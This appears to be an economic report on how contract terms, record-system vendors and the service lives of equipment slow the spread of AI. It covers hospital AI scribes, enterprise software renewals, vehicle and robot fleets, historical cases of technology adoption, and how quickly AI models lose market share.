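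The time saved is modest. The largest study compared 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres before and after 1,809 of them adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time than the trend among the other clinicians would predict, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the same software. The clinicians were not randomly assigned, and those who volunteered may have had more to gain.

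They also saw 0.49 more patients a week, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). For a clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week and 20-minute visits, the extra visits would take up about a quarter of the 40 minutes saved and raise the total number of visits by less than 1 percent.

Comparison groups matter because clinicians without scribes are getting faster too. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that, in a group of 3,442 physicians, scribe users cut their time on each note from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, while non-users went from 5.0 to 4.7. Scribe users therefore saved about 12 seconds more per note than non-users. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a larger saving in one emergency department, 72.6 seconds per patient, or 28 percent. *Impact of an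 Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports a 15 percent saving among nine clinicians whom observers timed in Singapore.

A randomised trial at UCLA Health avoids the problem of volunteers by assigning 238 doctors to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes, or about half a minute on a five-minute note. The researchers could not distinguish DAX's effect on time from zero. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that DAX improved doctors' scores on a well-being questionnaire by 2.8 points and Nabla by 2.7. DAX also reduced how demanding doctors found the work. Hospitals may be buying scribes mainly to prevent burnout among doctors, which would explain fast adoption despite small savings in time.

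AI scribes are improving quickly, so trials of 2024 versions may understate what current ones can do. But even a perfect scribe could save only the time that clinicians spend on notes. Clinicians also need to check the notes, because a scribe can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent one.

### What the record vendor controls

A clinician can use a standalone scribe without the record vendor's help by copying the draft into the patient's record. For the scribe to insert the draft directly, its supplier needs a connection that the vendor controls. Epic's marketplace for outside products listed 12 scribes in June 2025. DAX, Abridge and ThinkAndor accounted for more than 80 percent of installations.

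In February 2026 Epic released its own AI scribe. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* describes a built-in feature that drafts the note and queues up orders based on the conversation. A hospital that already uses Epic can try it without adding another supplier or building another connection. Slow turnover usually delays AI, but it speeds up the spread of built-in features like this one because the vendor can offer them to thousands of hospitals that are unlikely to switch.

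The same slow turnover hurts rivals. An outside scribe may be better than Epic's, but it depends on Epic, a competitor, for access to the record, and the hospital won't change its record system to get a better scribe. Hospitals that use a smaller record-system vendor may have to wait for it to build the feature or open a connection. The more AI does beyond writing text, such as placing orders or booking tests, the more access it needs and the more the vendor's decisions matter.

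### Which gains have to wait

| Use of AI | What has to change first |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes for a clinician to check | Almost nothing, if the record system accepts the draft |
| Reading scans from existing machines | Regulatory clearance and a link to the image archive |
| Faster scanning built into the machine | An upgrade from the maker or a new scanner |
| Replacing visits with automated care | Payment contracts, and sometimes licensing law |
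| A record system designed around AI | The old system's contract, plus a long migration |

Paying clinics per visit can stop them from adopting AI that reduces the number of visits. Suppose a clinic earns $120 a visit, and an AI system that answers routine questions would remove 1,000 visits a year. The clinic would save $50,000 in staff time but lose $120,000 in revenue. If insurers instead paid a fixed amount per patient per year, the clinic would save the $50,000 without losing revenue.

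Most clinics deal with several insurers, so one new contract may not be enough. If the clinic has to treat all its patients the same way, the AI pays for itself only once fixed payments cover more than 58 percent of them. With five insurers of equal size, the clinic needs three to agree, and their contracts may expire in different years. The first two to agree gain little, because the clinic still won't adopt the AI until a third joins. AI scribes avoid this problem because they fit the existing contracts, and any extra visits bring in extra revenue.

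Whether medical software needs approval depends on what it does. In the United States, software that looks for tumours on a scan generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, while an AI scribe that drafts notes for a clinician to check generally does not. An AI that diagnosed patients and prescribed for them without a clinician would face much more scrutiny, so a hospital that wanted to buy it would have to wait.

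Hospitals replace scanners more slowly. COCIR, the European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment, recommends that at least 60 percent of installed machines be no more than five years old and at most 10 percent be over ten. A hospital that replaced every scanner after eight years would meet that standard, but one on a ten-year cycle would not. Manufacturers have an interest in frequent replacement, so many hospitals probably keep their machines longer than COCIR recommends. If a hospital staggered its replacements over ten years, AI that comes only with new scanners would reach half its machines after five years. AI that reads the images could work with all the machines right away, but it could not shorten the scan itself.

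## Enterprise software: contract terms, renewals and old systems

Organisations depend every day on software that holds hospital records, customer lists, payroll, accounts and bank balances. Many companies run the same system for decades, even though they usually buy such software on contracts of one to three years, which should give a better product a chance fairly often.

### How companies pay for software

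Most large vendors sell *software as a service* (SaaS), meaning the vendor runs the program and customers pay a subscription to use it over the internet. Vendors usually charge per *seat*, a licence for one employee. A customer commits to a number of seats for a fixed term and normally cannot cut the number until the term ends. Many contracts then renew automatically unless the customer gives notice some weeks ahead.

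Suppose a company pays $1,200 a year for each of 1,000 seats under a contract that runs to the end of January 2028. By August 2026, AI agents answer so many customer queries that 400 seats stand idle. The company will still pay $720,000 for the idle seats before the contract ends. The agents have already changed how the company works, but the vendor's revenue will not reflect the change until 2028.

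Salesforce, the largest seller of customer relationship management (CRM) software, says in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that its contracts typically last 12 to 36 months. It generally invoices customers once a year, and its busiest quarter for renewals is November to January. Customers do not have to renew, and those who do can choose fewer seats, a shorter term or a cheaper product.

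Vendors also publish the revenue they have under contract but have not yet delivered, called the *remaining performance obligation*. A three-year contract worth $1 million a year adds $3 million to this figure when the customer signs. That contribution shrinks to nothing by the renewal date and returns to $3 million if the customer renews on the same terms.

At the end of January 2026, Salesforce had $72.4 billion of contracted revenue and expected to earn $35.1 billion of it within twelve months. That is about three-quarters of the $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion in total revenue it now expects for the period, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). If every customer had stopped signing contracts that February, Salesforce would still have earned most of the year's revenue.

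Salesforce loses about 8 percent of the annual value of its contracts each year, which it calls attrition. At that rate, half the value would be gone in about 8.3 years, a slower loss than in American motor insurance but a faster one than in American bank deposits. The loss rate at renewal is higher than 8 percent, because that figure is a share of all contracts, including those that could not end that year. If contracts last three years, only a third come up for renewal each year, and customers withdraw about 24 percent of the value up for renewal. With two-year contracts, they withdraw 16 percent. Some of that loss comes from customers who stay but buy less, so the share who leave must be lower.

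Vendors define these rates differently. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling IT requests, has for years reported a renewal rate of about 98 percent. It counts as losses only customers who leave altogether, and measures them against the contracts that came up for renewal, so its figure is not comparable with Salesforce's 8 percent.

Many investors prefer *net retention*, which also counts what continuing customers add. If a vendor's customers paid $1 million last year, and the vendor loses 8 percent of that revenue while the rest grows by 10 percent, those customers now pay $1.012 million and net retention is 101 percent. Attrition is the better measure of turnover, because price rises and new products can keep net retention above 100 percent even if customers leave every year.

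### Short contracts, old systems

Business software often serves as a *system of record*, the place a company looks for the authoritative version of an order, a balance or an employee's pay. Over time, the company adds its own approval rules, reports and connections to other programs. These stay in the software when the contract ends, unless the company moves them. On an August 2026 earnings call, Salesforce (2026) told investors about a Swiss customer that spends about $100 million a year with it and has built on its software for two decades, far longer than a typical Salesforce contract.

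After discussions with senior executives, Jacobides and Puntoni (2026) write in *The 3 forces quietly dismantling the business model* that many companies pay large sums for customer software and for resource-planning software, which runs their accounts, purchasing and stock, because switching is painful, whether or not they like the software. A company that keeps a system for twenty years on three-year contracts passes six renewal dates and stays each time, so most of the delay comes from the small share of customers that switch at renewal, as it does with household insurance.

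Replacing a system can go badly. Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core banking system, which records accounts and transactions, between 2008 and 2013 at a cost of about A$1.1 billion, nearly twice the original budget. The German supermarket chain Lidl abandoned a new inventory system in 2018 after spending about seven years and a reported €500 million on it. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its roughly five million customers to a new system. The data arrived intact, but the new platform failed, and normal service did not return until December. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

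These cases are famous because they went wrong or cost so much, so they don't show how often replacements fail. Surveys of failure rates often count late projects together with abandoned ones. But an executive whose old system still works has to weigh a modest yearly saving against a small chance of a failure like TSB's. Even Salesforce, which replaced its own resource-planning system in 2025, warns investors that unforeseen problems with the new one could harm its business.

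Vendors can force the decision by ending support for an old product, which cuts customers off from security fixes and updates for new tax rules. SAP, the German company whose resource-planning software many large firms run, originally planned to end standard support for its older suite in 2025. In 2020 it moved the date to the end of 2027 and offered paid support until 2030. The deadline gives thousands of firms a reason to reconsider a system they would otherwise keep.

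The 2027 deadline may not help AI-based rivals much. A firm that has to move by then is likely to choose a product that other large firms already use, and SAP's own newer suite is the obvious candidate. After paying for that migration, the firm will probably not consider another for ten years or more. As with American hospitals' record systems, a deadline that falls shortly before rivals are ready can postpone their chance to compete. SAP could still supply AI features through the new suite, so the deadline would delay its competitors more than it would delay the use of AI.

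### Share prices and cancellations in 2026

In early 2026, investors feared that AI agents would reduce the number of software seats companies need, and that AI coding tools would let customers write their own programs. The S&P software index fell about 20 percent in February, according to Jacobides and Puntoni, in a sell-off that some called the "SaaSpocalypse". By 10 April, an equally weighted index of 153 listed business-software companies had dropped 23.8 percent, according to *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

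Share prices can fall this far before any customer leaves, because most of a software company's value comes from profits expected after current contracts end. For example, if a vendor earns $100 million a year and future profits are discounted at 8 percent a year, all its future profits are worth $1.25 billion today. The next three years account for only about $258 million of that. If investors decide that profits after the third year will be 30 percent lower, the company loses about 24 percent of its value, roughly as much as the index did, even though every customer is still paying in full.

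Salesforce's shareholders had already lost about 38 percent in the year to January 2026, before the sell-off. Over the same year, the company's revenue rose 10 percent and its customer attrition held steady.

Customers do not appear to have left in large numbers at the renewals that followed. In August, Salesforce told investors that attrition was near its lowest level ever and that seats had grown over the year in its sales and service products and in Slack, its workplace messaging program. It also said contract terms were getting longer for new customers and renewals, in every customer group. In December its chief executive, Marc Benioff, repeated the claim about contract length and called seats "durable" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

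Executives have an interest in supporting the share price, and they gave no figures for seats or contract lengths. The contracted revenue in the company's accounts allows a partial check of what they said. The January and July amounts come from its annual report and the second-quarter results it published in August (Salesforce, 2026). The October amounts come from *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

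| Date in 2026 | Due within 12 months | Change on a year earlier | All contracted revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | $35.1 billion | +16% | $72.4 billion | +14% |
| 31 July | $33.5 billion | +14% | $66.3 billion | +11% |
| 31 October | $33.6 billion | +14% | $65.3 billion | +10% |

The totals have probably fallen since January because most renewals come at the end of the company's year. If customers were signing longer contracts, revenue due more than a year ahead should be growing faster than revenue due sooner. Subtracting one column from the other shows that the longer-term revenue grew only about 6 percent in the year to October, while revenue due sooner grew 14 percent. Longer terms on this year's deals would take time to affect these figures, because many of the contracts in force date from earlier years. Still, the lengthening must be small so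 far, or recent.

If Salesforce's contracts have become longer, that counts against the idea that better AI shortens the wait to replace software, because that idea predicts shorter contracts. Buyers may have signed for longer because they plan to keep the system whatever happens to AI, or because Salesforce offered them a better price. In either case, the turnover rate has gone down.

Acquisitions also inflate the growth figures. Salesforce bought the data-management company Informatica in November 2025, and without it, revenue growth in the quarter to October 2026 would have been between 8 and 9 percent instead of 13. The company expects growth to slow to between 8 and 10 percent in the next quarter, when the year-earlier figures will also include Informatica for most of the period. Its forecast was about 1 percent below what analysts had hoped for, and the shares dropped more than 10 percent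 in after-hours trading. Shares in Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, also fell in November 2026 because of a weak subscription forecast, even though its results beat expectations, according to Riley (2026), in *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*.

Customers could not cut seats until their contracts came up for renewal. If three-year contracts were spread evenly, only about one-sixth came up between the start of February and the end of July. If every customer who renewed had cut its seats by 40 percent, a vendor would have lost nearly 7 percent of its contract value in half a year, and Salesforce could hardly have described a loss of that size as near-record-low attrition. But if only one in twenty of them had done so, the loss would have been about a third of a percentage point, too small for outsiders to notice. The year's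 data rule out sudden, widespread cuts, but they would look much the same at the start of a slow decline.

Some software seats seem to be disappearing. Two employees of the IT-services firm NTT DATA write in TechRadar's *The three forces reshaping the future of enterprise SaaS* that AI agents resolve so many tickets in some IT-support projects that the client needs far fewer people logging in. They give no numbers, and NTT DATA sells AI projects. Meanwhile, the software vendors Atlassian, Datadog and ServiceNow all reported in the summer that they were using AI to run parts of their operations and selling it as a product, according to PYMNTS's *SaaS Cashes In on Its Own Apocalypse* (2026). In 2026 Salesforce also agreed to buy two possible rivals that automate customer service, Fin for $3.6 billion and Cresta for $2.7 billion.

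The research firm Gartner forecast in July that AI agents would put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk between now and 2030. By 2030 this would be roughly 20 percent of subscription spending on such software (Davison 2026, *AI threatens $234bn in enterprise application software spend*). The risk comes from what Gartner calls agentic arbitrage, in which an agent completes a task across several programs so that fewer people need to open them.

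The $234 billion is a forecast of the most spending that could be exposed, and Gartner expects established vendors to take some of it from their own older products. If the $234 billion is a total for the whole period, it comes to around $50 billion a year. Gartner analyst George Brocklehurst also says that agents that carry out whole processes typically still need extensive help from service firms, which would slow their spread even among customers whose contracts have just ended.

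### Whether AI makes leaving cheaper

If AI coding tools made it cheap to move from one system to another, customers could switch vendors when their contracts came up for renewal. The best-documented case in Salesforce's favour came from David Friedberg, a guest on its August call who runs a plant-breeding company called Ohalo. His staff had spent months trying to adapt a rival's CRM product. One employee then set up Salesforce in under a month using Anthropic's Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Benioff said such a job might once have taken six months to a year.

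Ohalo is a poor guide to the cost of replacing an old system. Friedberg called it one of Salesforce's smallest customers, and he is a friend of Benioff's. Ohalo is also young, so it has few old records to move and few employees to retrain, while the Swiss customer has built up both over two decades.

Friedberg tried making a CRM program with AI over a weekend and gave up when he saw how much work it would take to maintain and secure it. But his company, Ohalo, has replaced all its specialised industry software with programs it writes itself. He concluded that the "SaaSpocalypse" is still happening for specialised tools, though not for general platforms. On this account, AI raises the share of customers who switch away from small, single-function programs, and it can make the system of record harder to replace because the new programs depend on it.

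Better measurements exist for changing code within one company. Engineers at Google reported in 2025 on 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model wrote about three-quarters of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. The developers liked the tool, which may have affected their estimate, but today's models are much better. The estimate also covers only the code changes, not the rest of the migration.

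If replacing a system costs $20 million and saves $3 million a year, it pays for itself in 6.7 years. If changing code is 30 percent of the cost and AI halves that part, the total falls to $17 million and the payback time to 5.7 years. Even if AI did all the coding for free, payback would still take 4.7 years. The rest of the cost is cleaning up old data, testing, retraining staff and running both systems until the new one is shown to work. AI could help with these too, and an agent that can test every transaction type overnight might help a bank more than one that writes code. At TSB, the failure came after the data had moved successfully, when customers started using the new platform.

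Cheaper migration does not necessarily favour newcomers, because AI tools can also help customers move from one established vendor to another. Salesforce began selling IT-support software in November 2025 and had more than 450 customers for it by August, some of whom had left ServiceNow.

### Renewing contracts for AI itself

Large companies that buy AI models directly from developers typically commit to spending a set amount over a year in return for a discount. Their first big contracts have started to come up for renewal, and customers have been renegotiating, Palazzolo reports in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information. Sellers normally try to get customers to commit to more at renewal, and the headline suggests that some have refused.

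A usage limit can make a customer reconsider an annual contract before it is due for renewal. Managers at three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI said that Anthropic ends a customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. The customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which summarises The Information's reporting. OpenAI has been more flexible, and Anthropic's hard line has given OpenAI an opening, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

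Say a company commits $12 million for a year of AI usage at a 20 percent discount, which buys usage worth $15 million at full price. If its staff find the product useful and use it twice as fast as planned, the company reaches the limit after six months. Each further unit then costs 25 percent more, so the company has to decide on its spending again half a year early. Under an ordinary seat contract, a customer who uses the software twice as much pays the same until the term ends. Usage pricing therefore makes the timing of decisions depend partly on usage and less on the calendar, especially for the heaviest users.

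Those three software firms already buy from two developers, so they can move work from one to the other without ending a contract. To switch models, a firm changes the connection, tests its instructions on the new model and fixes what breaks. That can take real effort if its procedures depend on how one model behaves, as in Tewari's analysis, but the firm's records stay where they are. Replacing a system of record means moving the records themselves, along with the rules about who may see and change them.

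Salesforce has connected its software to Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and, since December, OpenAI's ChatGPT. The permissions and workflows that a customer has set up in Salesforce still apply, so an employee can ask any of the three assistants about a client. The AI is added to the system the customer already uses. A customer could switch assistants at almost any time, but like a hospital that runs Epic, it would get its AI through a vendor it is unlikely to leave.

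Easy switching puts pressure on AI prices. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, can set the price without winning market share, because paying customers can always threaten to use them. Software vendors face the same bargaining. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday have offered new discounts on AI products as customers became choosier.

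AI pricing makes offers hard to compare. Vendors often charge for AI in tokens, credits or other units of their own, on top of the price per seat. Haritha Khandabattu, an analyst at Gartner, says in *Why enterprise software is becoming harder* (Slater-Robins, 2026) that "credits get repriced, and metrics get renamed mid-contract". A buyer that cannot predict next year's bill under either contract has a reason to stay with its current supplier. A model is also harder to remove once a company has built it deeply into its own products, which matters to governments that want firms to drop the Chinese models they have adopted. For most office uses, though, a customer can replace a model much faster than the software underneath it. Paying for the old and new products at once is also less of a problem, because a company that pays by usage stops paying for most of what it stops using, apart from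 any unspent commitment.

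## Capital equipment: how long machines last and when they are scrapped early

A company that pays for AI by usage can change models in weeks, but one that wants a driverless truck or a more capable robot has to buy a machine. If it already owns one that works, it may wait until that one wears out. How fast AI spreads in driving, lifting and building therefore depends partly on how quickly owners replace vehicles, machine tools, robots and buildings.

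### How long machines last

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assigns a service life to each type of asset to estimate how much capital the country has. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, assumes that industrial robots last 12 years (Müller 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). The last two columns below assume a stock that is not growing and machines bought at evenly spread dates.

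| Asset | Service life | Share replaced each year | Half replaced after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 12 years | 8.3% | 6 years |
| Metalworking machinery, car industry | 14 years | 7.1% | 7 years |
| Light trucks | 17 years | 5.9% | 8.5 years |
| Metalworking machinery, primary metals | 27 years | 3.7% | 13.5 years |
| Factory buildings | 31 years | 3.2% | 15.5 years |
| Office buildings | 36 years | 2.8% | 18 years |
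| Houses with one to four homes | 80 years | 1.3% | 40 years |

Many of the official figures are old. BEA takes most machine lives from Treasury studies of the 1970s to 1990s and many building lives from the 1960s and 1970s, and it generally holds them constant. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns that the related depreciation rates may be out of date, since newer studies of used-asset prices found that buildings in particular lose value faster than those rates imply. A building can lose most of its value and stay in use, so faster depreciation doesn't mean that owners replace buildings sooner. BLS also notes that new technology shortens the lives of some assets, while others last longer because manufacturers build them better.

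Nobody counts the world's working robots directly, so the IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years and assumes every older robot is out of use. Müller reports that a 2000 study with manufacturers estimated a robot's life at closer to 15 years, and that low-cost robots probably last less than five. Tax rules in Germany and the United States let firms write a robot off in five or six years, well before most owners stop using it.

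By the IFR's method, factories had 5 million robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to its *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Those figures imply about 190,000 retirements, so more than two-thirds of the new robots were additions. The turnover formula leaves out these additions because it assumes a fixed stock. About 12 percent of the robots in use were less than a year old, although only about 4 percent of the previous stock had been retired.

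An old robot may also be able to use new AI. Industrial robots are by definition reprogrammable, so their owners can change their movements without altering the machine. A manufacturer could therefore give a ten-year-old arm better software if it can add the cameras and sensors the software needs. Mobile warehouse robots can often work in an existing building, whereas fixed conveyors may need a new layout. Shipments of professional service robots, a category that includes these machines, rose 24 percent in 2025 to almost 250,000.

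### Private cars and driverless taxis

In 2024, Americans had 289 million cars, pickups and other light vehicles in operation and bought just over 16 million new ones, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). New vehicles were therefore about 5.5 percent of the fleet. Owners scrapped 13 million, or 4.5 percent, and the fleet grew by the difference.

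If every vehicle sold from tomorrow were driverless and owners scrapped only older ones, half the fleet would be driverless after 10 years, and the last of today's vehicles would leave the fleet after 22 years. Normal replacement could not be faster than this, because the scenario assumes every buyer switches at once. If the driverless share of sales instead rose steadily from zero to 100 percent over 10 years, half the fleet would be driverless after about 15.5 years.

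The fleet's average age rose by two months for the second year running, to 12.8 years. Kelley Blue Book gives S&P's averages as 14.5 years for passenger cars and 11.9 for light trucks. Dividing the fleet by annual sales implies a vehicle life of about 18 years, and dividing it by annual scrappage implies 22, so BEA's estimate of 17 years for light trucks may be a little short.

Driverless taxis are still a tiny share of this stock. Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled just over 3,000 of its cars for a software update in December 2025. Even if American companies had 10,000 driverless taxis by late 2026, they would make up about one in 29,000 vehicles.

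A taxi can do the work of several private cars, however, because most private cars stand idle nearly all day. The average American vehicle covers roughly 11,000 miles a year. If a driverless taxi carried passengers for 44,000 miles a year, about 36 million taxis, or a little more than two years of vehicle sales, could take over half the country's driving. Households could use their old cars less without scrapping them.

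That estimate is optimistic for two reasons. Many people travel at the same hours, so a taxi replaces fewer cars at rush hour than its yearly mileage suggests. Taxi fleets also start small. Growing from 10,000 taxis to 36 million takes nearly twelve doublings, so a fleet that doubled every year would need almost twelve years, longer than the ten in the private-car calculation. The last doubling would take 18 million vehicles, more than Americans buy in a year. Driverless taxis could reach a large share of travel in a few big cities much sooner, since those cities need far fewer taxis.

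### Electric motors and telephone exchanges

Older technologies often took decades to spread. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite one study of 21 innovations that took 15 years, on average, to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use, and another of 265 in which most took 15 to 30. Because American railways began switching to diesel locomotives at different times, the industry as a whole took 25 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, while the median railway took only 8 to 10. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years. Farmers plant corn every year, so the delay must have come from something other than the life of an old asset.

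Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half by the early 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations opened. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright attributed much of the delay to old plants that were still serviceable, and David also stressed how much of the factory had to change. Steam-powered factories drove their machines by belts from long overhead shafts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought a limited gain. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings.

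Telephone exchanges are a cleaner test of what slows automation, because contracts could not have been the cause. AT&T dominated the American telephone industry, made its own equipment through subsidiaries and had plenty of capital. Yet *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) shows that the company took until almost ninety years after the invention of the automatic switch in 1889 to finish replacing its local operators. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Automatic switches served 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and they replaced the last operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, off California.

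The early delay came partly from the technology. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no real savings over operators, who were fast and accurate. The rest of the business also depended on operators. They timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and needed only the spoken name of an exchange, so dialling required new handsets, directories, accounting and lessons for the public. Engineers also had to print letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial an exchange's name.

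The later delay came mostly from market size. The number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers, so operators struggled most in big cities. By 1940 AT&T had wholly or partly automated 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample but only 7 percent of those outside the top 500. Automating small exchanges brought little benefit until the equipment improved or their towns grew.

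Wear and tear cannot explain that pattern. BEA gives most communications equipment a life of 15 years. If AT&T had replaced every switchboard with a dial system at that age from 1919 on, it would have converted nearly three-quarters of the network by 1930, more than twice the actual share. The company must have kept or renewed many manual boards because they were still the better choice for their towns. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulators let AT&T charge more when it invested in equipment, although being a regulated monopoly could have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

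### Whether farmers were slow to give up horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Many economists thought farmers had switched to tractors too slowly. One estimated that in 1929, for every corn-belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. Researchers blamed scarce credit, uncertain harvests and the way plantations organised their tenants.

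Manuelli and Seshadri modeled how fast farmers would have switched from horses to tractors if switching had been free. In their model, farmers rent tractors, horses and land for a year at a time, so they are never stuck with an old investment. Each year they choose the cheapest combination, given the period's actual prices, wages and interest rates. Adoption in the model still starts slowly and then speeds up, and the number of tractors stays close to the real number from 1910 to 1960.

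The researchers' index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, though the average price hardly changed. Wages also mattered, because horses needed more labour than tractors for the same work. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s, so horses were cheap to keep for about thirty years and then quickly became expensive. When the researchers held wages at their 1910 level, their model predicted about 30 percent fewer tractors than farms actually had in the late 1950s. When they held quality at its 1910 level, the shortfall was much larger. Farmers' adoption of tractors looks slow only if you ignore how much tractors improved between 1910 and 1960.

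That is a serious objection to treating a long lag as proof of inertia. In the turnover model, those fifty years would appear as a low switching share, which would usually be explained by habit or the cost of switching. On Manuelli and Seshadri's account, a farmer whose horses had all died in 1925 might sensibly have bought more horses. Farmers did keep investing in horses while the total number of horses fell. A manufacturer that renews a human-run service in 2026 after testing the AI version could also be making a sensible choice.

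The model does not fully rule out inertia, though. The researchers chose several of its settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and they estimated how readily farmers swapped one for the other from data for the same period, so the real test is how well the model fits the years in between. It does well on tractors but has horses disappearing much faster after 1940 than they did, which is the gap we would expect if farmers kept horses after they became unprofitable. The model also takes the quality and price of tractors as given. If slow sales discouraged manufacturers from improving their tractors, inertia could have delayed adoption in a way the model does not capture.

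Early tractors also did fewer jobs. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* shows that they spread rapidly in the few uses that suited them, but spread to other farm work only after general-purpose designs arrived. An adoption rate for all farms would therefore group farmers who were slow to buy with those who had no suitable tractor to buy.

If AI takes over enough office work to push down wages elsewhere, it will make labour-intensive methods cheaper to keep, just as falling farm wages made it cheaper to keep farming with horses in the early 1930s. The rapid spread of software in offices could then slow the spread of robots in warehouses and on building sites.

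### Machines that owners scrapped early

Owners sometimes scrap machines that have years of work left in them. The Norfolk and Western Railway was still building steam locomotives in 1953 and stopped running them in 1960, so its newest had at most about seven years of service, compared with the 28-year service life BEA uses for railway equipment. Diesels needed less fuel and fewer workers, and suppliers of steam parts began to disappear once other railways had switched.

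A subsidy can also lead owners to scrap machines early, for a short time. In the summer of 2009 the US government's "Cash for Clunkers" programme paid car owners $3,500 or $4,500 to trade in old vehicles for more efficient ones, and dealers had to destroy the old engines. Owners traded in about 680,000 vehicles, roughly 0.3 percent of the fleet, in under two months, and the programme cost nearly $3 billion. Many of the buyers would have bought a car within the next year anyway. At the same price per vehicle, retiring half of today's American fleet early would cost about $600 billion, and owners of newer cars would want more per car.

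Governments can also order owners to scrap machines. California required nearly all heavy trucks and buses on its roads to have engines from model year 2010 or later by January 2023, whatever the condition of the old engine. Mandates often give owners a long time to comply. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a 1990 US law required oil tankers to have double hulls but let some single-hulled ships continue until 2015.

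For AI, the cost gap between old and new machines will often depend on whether the old one has a paid operator. Suppose a haulage company can sell a working truck for $50,000 and buy a driverless one for $250,000, which saves $80,000 a year in drivers' pay. The new truck pays for itself in two and a half years, or a little over three if everyone sells at once and the old truck is worth nothing. A household that replaces a working car saves no wages. Taxi and haulage companies should therefore scrap vehicles early if driverless ones are reliable and legal, while most households would wait for the old car to wear out. Machine tools fall between the two, since one worker may look after several.

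### AI's own capital

The equipment that produces AI turns over much faster. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured each AI model version's share of revenue from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can change models by editing one line of their software. The median version from the leading group lost half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent of that share a year later. In the private-car calculation, the old fleet took ten years to fall to half of all cars, more than forty times as long.

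An AI model does not wear out, so it loses share only because better alternatives appear. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none. In programming, a version lost half its share in about nine weeks. In role-play this took about seven months, and in translation there was no measurable decline. Developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months, when most buyers have already left.

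These are shares of a fast-growing market. The median version that developers still sold after a year brought in only about 8 percent less revenue on OpenRouter than in its early weeks, because total revenue there had grown about twelvefold. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the loss would have been 67 to 78 percent if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' sales. OpenRouter's customers are also among those who can switch most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data, and those that have tested a model thoroughly for one purpose probably switch more slowly.

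Chips last longer than the models that run on them. Microsoft and Alphabet write servers off over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the period to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that this hardware goes out of date quickly and heat may make chips fail sooner, but owners can move older chips to less demanding work. It also says a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters.

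Model developers have a harder time recovering their spending. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in 2025 two developers, including OpenAI, did not have enough revenue left after paying for the computing that served customers to cover the lost value of their models, unless OpenAI's free users are left out. Much depends on what else development spending buys, because a developer carries data, methods and trained starting points into its next version. Its lead over its rivals shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year, much more slowly than a single version loses its share.

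The buildings and power equipment around the chips last for decades. BEA puts the service life of steam turbines at 32 years and of electrical transmission equipment at 33. Developers are mostly adding buildings and power equipment rather than replacing them, so they have to wait for construction but not for old assets to wear out. A data centre built this year could house several generations of chips.

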